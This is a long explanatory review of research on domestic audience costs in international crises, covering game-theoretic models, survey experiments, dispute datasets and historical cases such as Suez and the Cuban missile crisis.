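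Real leaders do bluff, or come close to it. Fearon acknowledged that they often make vague threats and later back down, which does not happen in the model's equilibrium. He suggested that they might not want to provoke the other side or alarm doves at home, or might worry that an ally would treat a firm threat as a promise of unconditional support. Snyder and Borghard give a reason close to Reiter's: leaders use a crisis to find out how determined the rival is, and want to be able to back down until they know. The public also has less to punish when a leader backs down from a vague threat.

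The two kinds of signal also overlap. Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, and that theorists who treated mobilisation only as money spent were too quick to dismiss it. An army already at the border makes fighting more attractive relative to withdrawing. Politicians seem to take both kinds of signal seriously. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report a survey experiment in which each kind affected Israeli parliament members' assessments of a state's resolve.

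### Why would voters punish a leader for avoiding a war?

A public threat commits a leader only if people at home will punish a retreat, and it is not obvious why they would. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, pointed out that bluffing is sometimes a good strategy, as any poker player knows. If a leader bluffs sensibly but backs down when the rival calls the bluff, voters have been spared a war and have no clear reason to be angry.

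Fearon gave two reasons why citizens might punish a leader who backs down. First, citizens designing a "wage contract" for their leader would want to promise to punish empty threats, because the country does better in crises when its leader fears such punishment. Second, people value national honour and resent a leader who damages it. Schultz found the first reason unsatisfying. It explains why voters would want to have made the promise, but keeping it after the leader has backed down does not win back what the country gave up. He thought national honour fitted many historical cases, but was not sure that acting on it was fully rational.

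Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, derives the punishment from voters' interest in having a competent leader. A leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters use the outcome to judge that ability. Competent leaders can expect to do well if they have to act, so they keep their promises. Only the least competent break theirs, which gives voters who see a broken promise good reason to vote for someone else. Voters punish the leader because they want a better one in future, and don't have to carry out a vow that goes against their interests. Schultz still found it unclear why voters should think less of a leader who threatened and then did nothing than of one who never threatened.

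A different argument, which Tarar and Leventoğlu trace to Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith and to Anne Sartori, rests on reputation. After a failed bluff, foreign governments are less likely to believe what the leader says. Diplomacy becomes less useful to the country, and voters can repair the damage by choosing a new leader whom foreign governments still believe. This works if foreign governments distrust the leader rather than the country. Otherwise the new leader inherits the distrust, and voters gain little from the change.

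Voters also have to find out whether backing down was a mistake, and politicians have reasons to mislead them. In Slantchev's model, when voters get this information from the government and its opponents, audience costs arise only in regimes between democracy and autocracy, and only under fairly restrictive conditions. News media can make audience costs possible in democracies too, if the law protects the media from political manipulation.

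Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, worked out which punishments a public would choose if it could commit to them in advance. The citizens in their model care about how much of a disputed resource their country gets and how much they suffer from a war, not about consistency. The leader has private information about the chance of winning a war, and may suffer less from it than the citizens do. The citizens first decide how likely the leader is to stay in office after each outcome. The leader then decides whether to start a crisis and, if so, whether to accept the other country's offer or fight.

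Suppose the country starts with 40% of the resource. War would be as bad for the citizens of each country as losing 10% of the resource, and half as bad for the leader as for a citizen. Under one of the best rules for the citizens, a leader who stays out of a crisis always stays in office, one who starts a crisis and settles has an 80% chance of staying, and one who fights has a 75% chance. The leader will then start a crisis only if the chance of winning a war is at least 50%. The other country offers 60% of the resource, and the leader accepts unless the chance of winning is above 70%. If every chance of winning from 0 to 100% is equally likely, war happens 30% of the time, even though the citizens have designed the leader's incentives to suit themselves.

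Now suppose that war would harm the citizens of each country as much as losing 50% of the resource. The best rule becomes harsher on settling, with 45% for a leader who settles and 65% for one who fights. To be sure of avoiding war, the other country has to offer 95% of the resource. It finds this worth doing, and the leader always accepts.

In both cases a leader who backs down is worse off than one who stayed out, and Ashworth and Ramsay prove that the best rule always has this feature. Otherwise leaders with poor prospects in a war would start crises too, and the other country would stop making generous offers. But citizens should punish backing down more than fighting only when war is costly enough that 1 − *y* < 2*γc*<sub>H</sub> + *c*<sub>F</sub>, where *y* is the home country's initial share, *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>F</sub> are the costs of war to the home and foreign countries,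 and *γ* is the fraction of the home cost that the leader bears. In that case, the public may even have good reason to reward a leader for choosing war, if that makes the other country give way. When war is less costly, citizens do better to punish fighting more, because their leader is already too willing to fight. Fearon's intuition is therefore right in only some crises.

Those results assume that citizens see only that the leader settled, not the terms. In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay 2019), citizens who can see the terms set a minimum and punish any leader who accepts less. In one example, a country that starts with half of the resource gets eleven-twelfths of it this way. The rival offers exactly the minimum and the leader accepts, so the citizens never have to punish anyone. A historian would therefore find no leaders who lost office over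 a bad settlement, even though fear of losing office was what led to the good settlements.

The model does not fully resolve Schultz's objection, because its citizens simply apply the rule and make no decision once the crisis is over. Its leaders also do not differ in ability, so voters lose nothing by replacing one. If the president who backed down were clearly better than the challenger, voters would have a reason to forgive the retreat, and a rival state that expected this would have less reason to believe the threat.

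### What an opposition party reveals

In *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998), Schultz proposed another way for democracies to make threats believable, one that works even if voters don't care about broken promises. In the model, a government and an opposition party each declare publicly whether they support using force. The rival state considers both declarations before deciding what to do, and voters later judge the parties by the outcome.

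An opposition party competes with the government for office, so it has little reason to help the government bluff. If the public does not want a war, the opposition can gain by saying so, and the rival will hear it. During the Suez crisis of 1956, a defender of the British government complained in Parliament that Cairo Radio had relayed nearly all of Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell's speeches and none of Prime Minister Anthony Eden's. If the opposition supports the threat instead, the rival learns that even the government's competitors expect a war to be popular or successful. The rival cannot learn this from the support of a party that would be in danger if it dissented.

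Governments that expect this scrutiny should make fewer threats, but those threats should work more often. Schultz contrasts this with the older view that democracies are peaceful because war is politically risky for their leaders. On that view, a state facing a democratic threat has more reason to doubt it and should resist more often. If open politics reveals a government's intentions, the state should resist less often, and Schultz's data on past disputes favoured this prediction. Fearon's theory also predicts less resistance, so the result cannot show whether rivals were responding to the opposition or to leaders' fear of punishment at home.

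An opposition party's motives can also make its stance harder to interpret. A party that expects an easy victory may still oppose the war, because winning would make the government more popular. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, add that an opposition may control resources the government needs, so its dissent can make the government less able to fight as well as signal weak resolve. They apply this argument to the Quasi-War of 1798 between the United States and France.

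## Survey experiments on punishing leaders who back down

Fearon's theory assumes that ordinary people think worse of a leader who makes a threat and abandons it than of one who never made a threat. Historical cases are a poor test of this assumption because leaders who expect a furious reaction will avoid threats they might have to abandon. The retreats that do happen are therefore mostly ones that leaders expected the public to forgive.

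Political scientists have got round the problem with survey experiments, in which they describe an imaginary crisis to many people. Each person reads one of two versions that differ in a single detail, such as whether the president made a threat. Because the versions are assigned at random, if one group approves of the president much less than the other, that detail is almost certainly the reason.

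### An invasion that the president doesn't stop

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, ran the experiment that most later ones copy. In 2004, he surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults. All the respondents read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. He randomly varied whether the invader was a democracy or a dictatorship, whether its army was strong or weak, and whether its victory would harm American interests, so that his result would not depend on one kind of crisis.

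Some respondents then read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened to use force but didn't do so. Both stories ended with the invader taking over its neighbour, so the empty threat was the only difference between them. In a later account, *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) reports that 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out and 49% disapproved of the one who made the empty threat. He measures the audience cost as the difference, which is 16 percentage points, with a margin of about 6 points either way. The effect is clear, though about half of those who read about the empty threat did not disapprove of how the president had acted.

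Tomz also described presidents who escalated further before backing down, and found that the audience cost rose with the level of escalation. Trager and Lynn Vavreck point out that the rise came from retreats after fighting had begun, and that a display of force beforehand added nothing Tomz could detect. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which audience costs have to rise before any fighting starts.

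Trager and Vavreck tested whether a president could increase the public's punishment for backing down through words alone. They found that abandoning a specific threat brings more punishment than abandoning a vague one. They contrast President George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with Kennedy's statement that ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba would be turned back. If Kennedy had let such a ship through, everyone would have known that he had broken his word, whereas Bush could have argued about what his words meant.

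Tomz compared backing down with staying out, but a leader who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting. Trager and Vavreck's experiment allows that comparison because they measured approval after every way their imaginary crisis could end, including a victorious war and a failed one. They concluded that a president might prefer a losing war to a retreat. The most popular ending was a concession by the other country.

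Americans disliked presidents of either party who went back on their word, but their judgments of wars depended on the president's party. Democratic presidents were more popular than Republican ones after a lost war, and Republican presidents were more popular after a peaceful outcome, particularly among independents. When the opposition in Congress was critical, a Democratic president could be more popular after fighting and losing than after staying out of the crisis. Such a president would have a reason to fight besides keeping a promise, and a foreign government that considered only audience costs would underestimate the risk of war.

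### Punishment for the threat and punishment for the retreat

People may dislike two things about a leader who makes an empty threat: the threat itself and the failure to carry it out. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) separated them by also asking about a leader who made the threat and then used force. The drop in approval from staying out to following through is the belligerence cost. The further drop from following through to backing down is the inconsistency cost, and the two add up to the whole audience cost. The method is slightly imprecise because people who read about a leader following through are judging the use of force as well as the threat.

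Kertzer and Brutger's American respondents rated the leader who backed down 1.36 points lower than the one who stayed out, on a scale from 1 to 7. Belligerence accounted for 0.56 points of this difference and inconsistency for 0.80. An experiment like Tomz's would have attributed all 1.36 points to the empty threat, even though about two-fifths of the difference came from people who disliked the use of force. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about consistency.

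Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated this experiment in seven democracies in early 2023. They recruited about 3,000 people online in each country, matched to the population by age and sex. In all seven, a leader who backed down was less popular than one who stayed out. The average drop was 0.66 points, or 11% of the scale's range. Their supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, gives the figures for each country. In the table below, a minus sign means that the leader lost approval.

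| Sample | Whole audience cost | Belligerence part | Inconsistency part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| United States | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| All seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |
| Kertzer and Brutger (United States) | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

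The average effect is about half the size of the original, but the two American samples suggest that this doesn't count against the theory. Americans punished inconsistency slightly more in 2023 than in the original experiment. The total effect shrank because using force lowered their rating of the leader in the original experiment but raised it in 2023. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suspect that the war in Ukraine had made confronting an invader more popular, though they can't demonstrate this. They designed the study to test whether effects have the same direction everywhere, and warn that it is too small to compare their sizes reliably.

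The inconsistency cost is a better guide than the total audience cost to whether a threat is believable. Once a leader has made a threat, fighting cannot undo the belligerence cost, so only the inconsistency cost gives the leader a reason to carry it out. That cost is only 0.20 points in Israel but almost 2 points in Nigeria, even though Nigeria's total is smaller. A foreign government that ranked the seven countries by total audience cost could easily misjudge which leaders had the most reason to carry out their threats.

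Much of the disagreement over belligerence is between hawks, who favour using force, and doves, who oppose it. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues scored each respondent's hawkishness from 1 to 5. Their pooled estimates imply that the most dovish respondents take off 0.46 points for belligerence and 0.39 for inconsistency, while the most hawkish add 0.90 for belligerence and take off 1.35 for inconsistency. Both groups therefore disapprove of a leader who bluffs, but hawks object only to the retreat, while doves object at least as much to the threat. A leader who depends on doves has less to gain from them by carrying out a threat, as Kertzer and Brutger had argued. Hawkishness can't explain all the results in the table, since the Israeli sample was fairly hawkish and still punished belligerence.

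### Reputation or incompetence

Tomz found that people disapprove of empty threats partly because they worry about the country's reputation. This fits the argument that voters want to replace a leader whom foreign governments no longer believe. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on a political science blog, describes an attempt to test that argument. The researchers asked some Americans about an American president who backed down and others about a leader of a named foreign country who did the same. Americans also disapproved when the foreign leader bluffed, which they would have no reason to do if they cared only about the reputation of the United States.

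The audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents were less approving of a foreign leader who stayed out. The test is clever but doesn't quite rule out reputation as the explanation. An American might think that a foreign leader who bluffs has damaged his own country's standing, and disapprove of him for doing his job badly.

Voters may punish leaders who back down mainly because they seem incompetent. According to Nomikos and Sambanis, in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), earlier experiments mixed up several reasons for disapproval, and most of the measured audience cost came from the impression that the leader was incompetent. This is close to Smith's theory that voters treat a broken threat as evidence about a leader's ability. If they are right, a leader could more easily avoid punishment by showing that the retreat was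 sensible.

### Retreats with a good excuse

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that American respondents punished a president much less for backing down when he explained that new information had changed his mind. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, asked whether Donald Trump's unusually loyal supporters would not punish him at all. Republicans and Democrats punished him about equally for an empty threat, but he could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest.

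This leniency is reasonable for voters, since nobody should want a president to start a war based on information that has turned out to be wrong. But it weakens the signal a threat sends, because a rival who expects the president to find a good excuse has less reason to believe the threat. Such excuses are easier to find because presidents usually know things about a crisis that voters can't check. An excuse may work less well outside an experiment, though, where opposition politicians and journalists would dispute it.

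Leaders can also pledge to stay out of a war and then join it. Americans punish this too, but less than they punish an abandoned threat, partly because they respond differently to new information in the two cases. If the same holds elsewhere, domestic audiences add less credibility to a leader's promises of restraint than to threats.

*Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026) argues that public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders more flexibility in a crisis. If voters will accept a cyberattack as a serious response, a leader who has made a threat can order one instead of invading or backing down. For the same reason, the rival could not be sure that a public threat committed the leader to war.

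### Chinese and Russian audiences

All of these respondents lived in democracies. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li 2018) describes how Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen surveyed 5,375 adults in China in three waves in 2014 and 2015. The first two waves used Tomz's invasion scenario. Disapproval was 12 points higher when the Chinese government made a verbal threat and backed down than when it stayed out, compared with 16 points in the United States.

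That average combines two very different results, 5.6 points in the first wave and 14 in the second. Li and Chen also changed the way people gave their answers between waves, so it is hard to know whether the difference came from a change in opinion or in the questionnaire. Their respondents came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population. They do not seem to have been too frightened to criticise the government, since about 41% disapproved of its actions across all versions of the story.

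The third wave used a more realistic story about a Chinese commitment to a United Nations peacekeeping operation, and people again disapproved when the government didn't keep its word. They mostly said they were worried about China's international reputation. The *Duck of Minerva* post plays down that motive, but the two findings are compatible if people cite reputation to explain disapproval that has other causes.

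In a one-party state, disapproval still has to reach someone who can act on it. Li and Chen asked people how they would respond if they were unhappy with the government's foreign policy, and many mentioned social media, the press, local complaint offices or the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Li and Chen argue that the government would take notice because online anger can turn into street protest. However, they also cite research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, which found that Chinese censors tolerate much online criticism but not posts that could set off mass protest. Citizens can therefore voice disapproval, but the state intervenes when it might lead to punishment.

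Weeks's theory of autocratic audience costs does not depend on the general public, and researchers can't easily run experiments on a ruling committee. Surveys of Chinese citizens can show that one part of her theory, that people under an autocrat dislike a retreat, is plausible, but they can't show that the people with the power to remove the leader feel the same way.

Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston have also run experiments in China, as have Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, and Michal Smetana published one on Russia in 2025. All of these experiments suggest that citizens of dictatorships disapprove of leaders who back down, so the dislike of empty threats does not seem to depend on having a vote. People in an AI-directed state might therefore dislike empty threats just as much, but nobody there could turn a drop in approval into a penalty.

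### What people in the threatened country expect

A threat that ties a leader's hands is useful only if the other side knows that they are tied. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) studied this in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* by making Americans the target of the threat. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute in 2035 over an American military base in a country whose neighbour and rival, Country A, wants the Americans gone. In some versions A's leader threatens to remove the base by force. The United States says that it will stay, and A does nothing. Half of the respondents read that A was a democracy, and the rest that it was a dictatorship.

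Takei and colleagues then asked respondents whether the people of Country A would approve of their leader's handling of the situation. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made an empty threat than when he had made none. Americans therefore expect foreign publics to react much as the publics surveyed in the other experiments do.

Respondents expected this about equally for both types of regime. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found threats from the two about equally believable. Before respondents knew how the story ended, a threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. These results don't support Fearon's conjecture that democracies have an advantage in signalling.

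The difference that Takei and colleagues found between democracies and dictatorships is not statistically significant, but it could still be real. Their figures imply a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the true audience cost could be anywhere from about 7 points higher in democracies to about 13 points higher in dictatorships. The experiment makes it unlikely that perceived disapproval is much higher in democracies, but it can't rule out that it is modestly higher.

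Takei and colleagues also asked only about approval, whereas Fearon's conjecture concerns how easily people can punish a leader. A respondent could sensibly think that a dictator's people would be furious with him but that he would be quite safe. The results on credibility avoid this problem, since respondents could take a dictator's safety into account when they judged how likely an attack was. But people may take a threat seriously for reasons unrelated to a domestic audience, such as the damage to a country's reputation abroad if it is caught bluffing, and the experiment can't distinguish those reasons from domestic audience costs.

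Takei and colleagues surveyed the public, although officials would assess a real threat. They defend this choice by citing earlier work in which members of the Israeli parliament judged a state's resolve in much the same way as ordinary Americans did.

### From disapproval to losing office

In Fearon's theory, a drop in approval matters only if the leader fears it. In the summer of 2006, Tomz and three students put the invasion scenario to members of the British House of Commons. Of the 27 who read that a prime minister had made an empty threat, 59% thought that most British voters would disapprove. Of the 20 who read that the prime minister had stayed out, 15% thought so. With only 47 respondents, the 44-point difference is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but it suggests that politicians expect to lose approval if they make an empty threat. They may also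 overestimate how many voters would disapprove. In Tomz's American sample, slightly under half of voters disapproved of the empty threat.

Tomz also asked members of parliament whether a democratic leader or a dictator is more likely to lose power at home after backing down, a question Takei and colleagues left out. In response, 46% chose the democrat, 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator said he has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong, so a retreat may encourage his rivals to move against him. They would presumably have thought differently about a dictator with no rivals left.

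None of these experiments can measure whether backing down hurts a leader at the next election. Respondents judge one decision within minutes of reading about it, without having to consider the economy, scandals or an opposing candidate. A voter who disapproves of a bluff may vote for the president anyway. Trager and Vavreck cite research on real leaders by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, which found that democratic leaders who won a war or stayed out of a crisis did not stay in office longer than those who lost a war. This may be because foreign crises have little effect on elections, or because leaders pick wars they can survive losing. The second explanation would involve the same selection problem that led Tomz to use experiments.

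A survey also cannot show that a leader chose to fight, or to keep quiet, because of what voters might do. Trager and Vavreck open their article with an example of evidence that can. On a White House tape from 1971, the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, advised President Richard Nixon to put off the withdrawal from Vietnam so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. The tape also shows that a leader who fears punishment for a retreat can sometimes postpone it until after the vote.

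## Audience costs in crisis statistics and archives

Political scientists have studied large collections of past disputes to find out whether audience costs affect real crises. They usually rely on the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which lists threats and uses of force between states since 1816.

The early results supported Fearon. In *Audience costs and interstate crises*, Partell and Palmer (1999) combined the disputes with data on political institutions and military strength and found strong support for his model. Democratic leaders were less likely to back down. Contrary to the model, relative military strength also affected how crises ended. Other researchers found that crises between two democracies involved less activity, as Fearon had predicted. Schultz found that states resisted threats from democracies less often.

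*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) re-examined the datasets behind these findings and found that they contain few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. A dispute enters the main dataset whenever one state uses force against another, so a navy seizing a fishing boat without warning counts, even though no leader has made a threat to back down from. Researchers had also often counted a threat as successful if the target took no military action, but such a target may have ignored the demand rather than given in.

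Downes and Sechser used a dataset Sechser had built of 210 demands that states backed with a threat of force between 1918 and 2001. Threats from democracies worked no more often than threats from other states. This doesn't rule out a moderate advantage. If a third of the threats came from democracies and 40% of all threats succeeded, for example, the margin of error for the difference in success rates would be about 14 percentage points. The dataset also covers only demands that the target change something, so it provides little evidence about warnings meant to prevent an attack.

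### Why punishment is hard to observe

One way to test for audience costs is to check whether democratic leaders who back down lose office. Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco tried something like this in 2000 and, according to Snyder and Borghard, found that audience costs did not add to the punishment of democratic leaders. Schultz objected that all tests of this kind face the selection problem that led Tomz to use experiments, because the leaders who would be punished most for a retreat take the most care to avoid one.

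Suppose leaders in two countries can bluff for a prize worth 10, and a bluff has an even chance of working. If it fails, the leader backs down and the voters impose a penalty. In the first country the penalty is 2, so a bluff is worth 4 on average and leaders bluff often. In the second the penalty is 20, so a bluff is worth −5 on average and leaders never bluff. A researcher who counted punished leaders would find many in the first country and none in the second, and might wrongly conclude that voters in the second would not punish a failed bluff.

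Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think Schultz takes the argument too far. A threat can tie a leader's hands only if the leader runs some risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes make threats and then back down. In the example, punished leaders would appear in the second country as soon as a few leaders there misjudged a rival.

Schultz himself dealt with the problem by looking at how often rivals resist threats, which researchers can observe even if no leader ever backs down. Rivals should resist less often when the leader making the threat has more to fear at home.

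### Which autocracies have an audience

Weeks used this test to compare different kinds of autocracy. In her theory, a leader faces audience costs only if a domestic audience is ready to act together, dislikes a retreat and has visible power to punish the leader.

She compares plotting against a leader to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Every minister may want the leader gone, but one who moves alone faces ruin. To succeed, they need a safe way to learn what the others intend. A leader who controls the secret police can deny them one. He can also fill high offices with people who would fall with him, as Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia did by promoting ministers from humble backgrounds. In Argentina, by contrast, no member of the military junta that ruled from 1976 to 1983 could pack it with cronies,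 and its members removed three leaders.

Weeks sees no reason why elites should mind a retreat less than voters do, but she does not test this assumption. The visibility condition requires only that foreigners know somebody could remove the leader. Before and after the Cuban missile crisis, *The Times* of London ran stories about Khrushchev's political difficulties, so outsiders could see that his position was insecure. They would find a new regime much harder to judge, because nobody yet knows whether its rules will hold.

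Weeks analysed 1,582 disputes from 1946 to 1999. As in earlier studies, democracies met less resistance than autocracies as a group. When she separated the autocracies by type, most of that advantage disappeared. The table gives her estimates for a typical dispute over a government's policy, after allowing for military strength, distance, alliances and other differences.

| Regime making the challenge | Chance that the target responds with military action |
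|---|---|
| Stable democracies | About 27% |
| Single-party regimes | About 27% |
| Monarchies in which the ruling family can remove the monarch | About 27% |
| Military regimes | About 37% |
| New democracies | 44% |
| Personalist regimes | 48% |

In these estimates, only personalist regimes and recently changed autocracies differ from stable democracies at the 95% confidence level. Among autocracies, a country's score on a standard scale of democracy did not explain how much resistance it met. Schultz's theory about opposition parties does not easily explain the single-party result, because single-party regimes usually ban public opposition.

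Targets might instead resist personalist regimes because dictators who fear a coup often weaken their own armies, which standard measures of military strength may miss. Weeks considers this unlikely to explain the result, since a challenger's share of military strength did not predict resistance among the other regimes. Downes and Sechser's objections are harder to answer, because she used the dataset and measure of success they criticised.

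Even if her estimates are right, more than half of the challenges from personalist regimes in such disputes would meet no military response. By analogy, threats from an AI-directed state with no domestic audience might be less effective, but foreign governments would still have reasons to take them seriously.

### A public that has to hear about the bluff

Weeks's elites, such as a politburo, know without newspapers when their leader has backed down, but voters usually don't. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that leaders can use audience costs to make threats credible only if the press is free. A leader who controls the news can hide a failed bluff, and the opposition will struggle to expose it. On their account, democratic leaders tie their hands twice, first by allowing an independent press and then by making a public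 threat.

Potter and Baum review research showing that, even where the press is free, journalists often follow the government's account of foreign affairs because they depend on officials for information. This dependence is strongest early in a conflict, when the public knows least and is most inclined to support its leader. Voters also pay little attention to foreign policy. Potter and Baum conclude that democratic leaders may still be able to signal more credibly than other leaders, but that the effect is probably limited and varies with the situation. Because their article is a review, it argues for including the press in the theory but does not measure how much the press matters.

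### Estimating each country's audience costs

Many of these studies use regime type as a stand-in for audience costs, which assumes part of what they are supposed to test. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) instead estimates a separate audience cost for each country from its behaviour.

In the model, each pair of countries plays a game that repeats every month. In any month the two are at peace, in a crisis or at war. Both governments choose at the same time between a peaceful act, a crisis-level act such as a threat, and a war-level act such as an attack. The more hostile choice determines whether the next month begins in peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost if it lowers the level of hostility while its opponent does not. If two armies face each other and only country A withdraws, A incurs the cost, but neither country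 does if both withdraw in the same month.

The governments in the model look ahead, so each one's choices depend on what it expects the other to do. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated the audience costs that made the model best fit what 179 pairs of countries did each month from 1993 to 2007. About 95% of those months were peaceful. They inferred each country's audience cost from how often it started disputes and how often it backed down, after allowing for trade, military strength and other influences.

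The method allowed for countries to benefit from backing down, but every estimate was a penalty. Democracies had larger audience costs on average, though Turkmenistan and Belarus also had large ones, and South Korea's were similar to North Korea's. Democracies with long-standing rivals tended to have smaller costs, perhaps because voters who live under threat give their leaders more freedom. Personalist leaders had smaller costs than democratic ones, as Weeks would expect. Press freedom correlated only weakly with larger costs (0.13). A country's democracy score also correlated weakly with its costs (0.18), so it is a poor substitute for measuring them directly.

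Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the model to calculate what would happen if one country's audience costs rose slightly, and did this for each country in every pair. The country whose costs rose became less likely to back down in 78% of cases, and its opponent became more likely to back down in 75%. This made starting a dispute more attractive, and in 81% of cases the country became more likely to start one, despite the larger penalty it would face if it backed down. But its opponent became less likely to start one in 84% of cases.

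On balance, peace became more common in 65% of cases. When both countries' audience costs rose together, peace became more common in 80% of pairs. Audience costs can therefore make a country more aggressive but still reduce conflict overall, because they deter its opponents.

These percentages count cases and don't show how large the changes are. They also come from raising audience costs in the fitted model while holding everything else fixed, which nobody has observed in a real country. The estimated penalty includes anything that makes backing down unattractive, such as a dictator's pride or a loss of standing abroad, so the estimates can't show that domestic audiences imposed it.

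### Looking for punishment in the archives

Snyder and Borghard looked for more direct evidence in particular crises. From the crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an autocracy, they picked those that seemed most favourable to Fearon's theory. They could not find a clear case in which the public opposed military action before the threat and then punished its leader for not taking it, which would have been the best evidence.

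They also considered whether leaders' threats had been clear enough to bind them. Snyder and Diesing, whose study of twentieth-century crises Putnam had also cited, found no threat that created a commitment where none had existed. Leaders who issued a plain ultimatum had almost always already decided to fight.

The Suez crisis of 1956 was a rare exception. On 30 October, Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its troops back from the Suez Canal and let British and French forces occupy positions there. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, refused. The two countries bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped on 6 November after the United States threatened to withhold financial help from Britain.

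In September, 49% of British respondents had opposed giving Egypt such an ultimatum and 34% had supported it. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The Labour opposition attacked him for using force, and only a group of Conservatives who had wanted a hard line from the start attacked him for stopping.

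Suez is strong evidence that voters can forgive a retreat from a policy they disliked. But American pressure gave Eden an explanation voters could understand, and in survey experiments a good explanation greatly reduces the penalty for backing down.

Voters punished President Carter over the Iran hostage crisis. On 17 April 1980 he said that if new sanctions failed to free the American diplomats held in Tehran, the only next step he could see was some sort of military action. A week later he launched a rescue mission, had to abandon it, and took no further military action. But 58% of Americans had already said in January that he should have acted more strongly. Snyder and Borghard searched American newspapers and found no direct complaint that he had broken his word. Pollsters never asked about that, so the polls don't measure how many people minded.

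India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, looks more like the leader in Fearon's model. In September 1959 he published India's correspondence with China about their disputed border, causing an outcry. He reportedly told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he gave up the territory. War followed in 1962. But Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru had chosen a hard line himself. At the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down, he decided on troop deployments that threatened a vital Chinese road.

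The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He looked for signs that leaders had used public statements to tie their own hands and that their rivals had understood this, and he found little evidence that this tactic had been important.

In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his hard-line diplomatic correspondence. Schultz quoted observers who thought this had made it hard for the government to back down. Snyder and Borghard reply that the public and several ministers were already demanding firmness, so publication added little to the pressure on Salisbury.

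### What Khrushchev noticed in 1962

Kennedy's advisers talked about punishment at home during the Cuban missile crisis. On 18 October the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, wrote in a note that the Republicans would probably win the House of Representatives if the missiles became operational. The day after the president's broadcast, Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed.

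It is less clear what Americans would have punished Kennedy for. Even before they learned of the missiles, 70% wanted tougher measures against Cuba, though not war. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later said the White House had issued its September warning because of domestic politics. Many voters who would have been angry at Kennedy for breaking a promise would also have been angry if he had promised nothing and let the missiles stay. Snyder and Borghard accept that audience costs worried the White House, but they consider those costs a by-product of opinions voters already held.

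Khrushchev considered American politics, but he seems to have seen voters as a reason for Kennedy to avoid a confrontation, and to have expected him to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections. By then the missiles would be ready to fire. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him that they would cause a "political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead.

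Later in the crisis Khrushchev publicly asked Kennedy to remove the American missiles from Turkey. His aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that it had not occurred to anyone that the publicity would make things harder for the White House. Snyder and Borghard conclude that Khrushchev had no coherent understanding of audience costs and that they were not why he withdrew his missiles.

Nasser paid attention to British public opinion in 1956, but it encouraged him to resist. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, films of a huge antiwar rally in London led him to cancel plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. This fits Schultz's theory about domestic opposition.

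### Can archives reveal audience costs?

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' doubts about the theory but don't think archives can settle the matter. A leader who makes a threat in order to be trapped by public opinion has good reason not to write that down, since the public might not react as the leader intended if it found out. The leader may also be acting on instinct, without putting the plan into words. Gartzke and Lupu add that studying a few promising crises does not test Fearon's claim that democracies back down less often.

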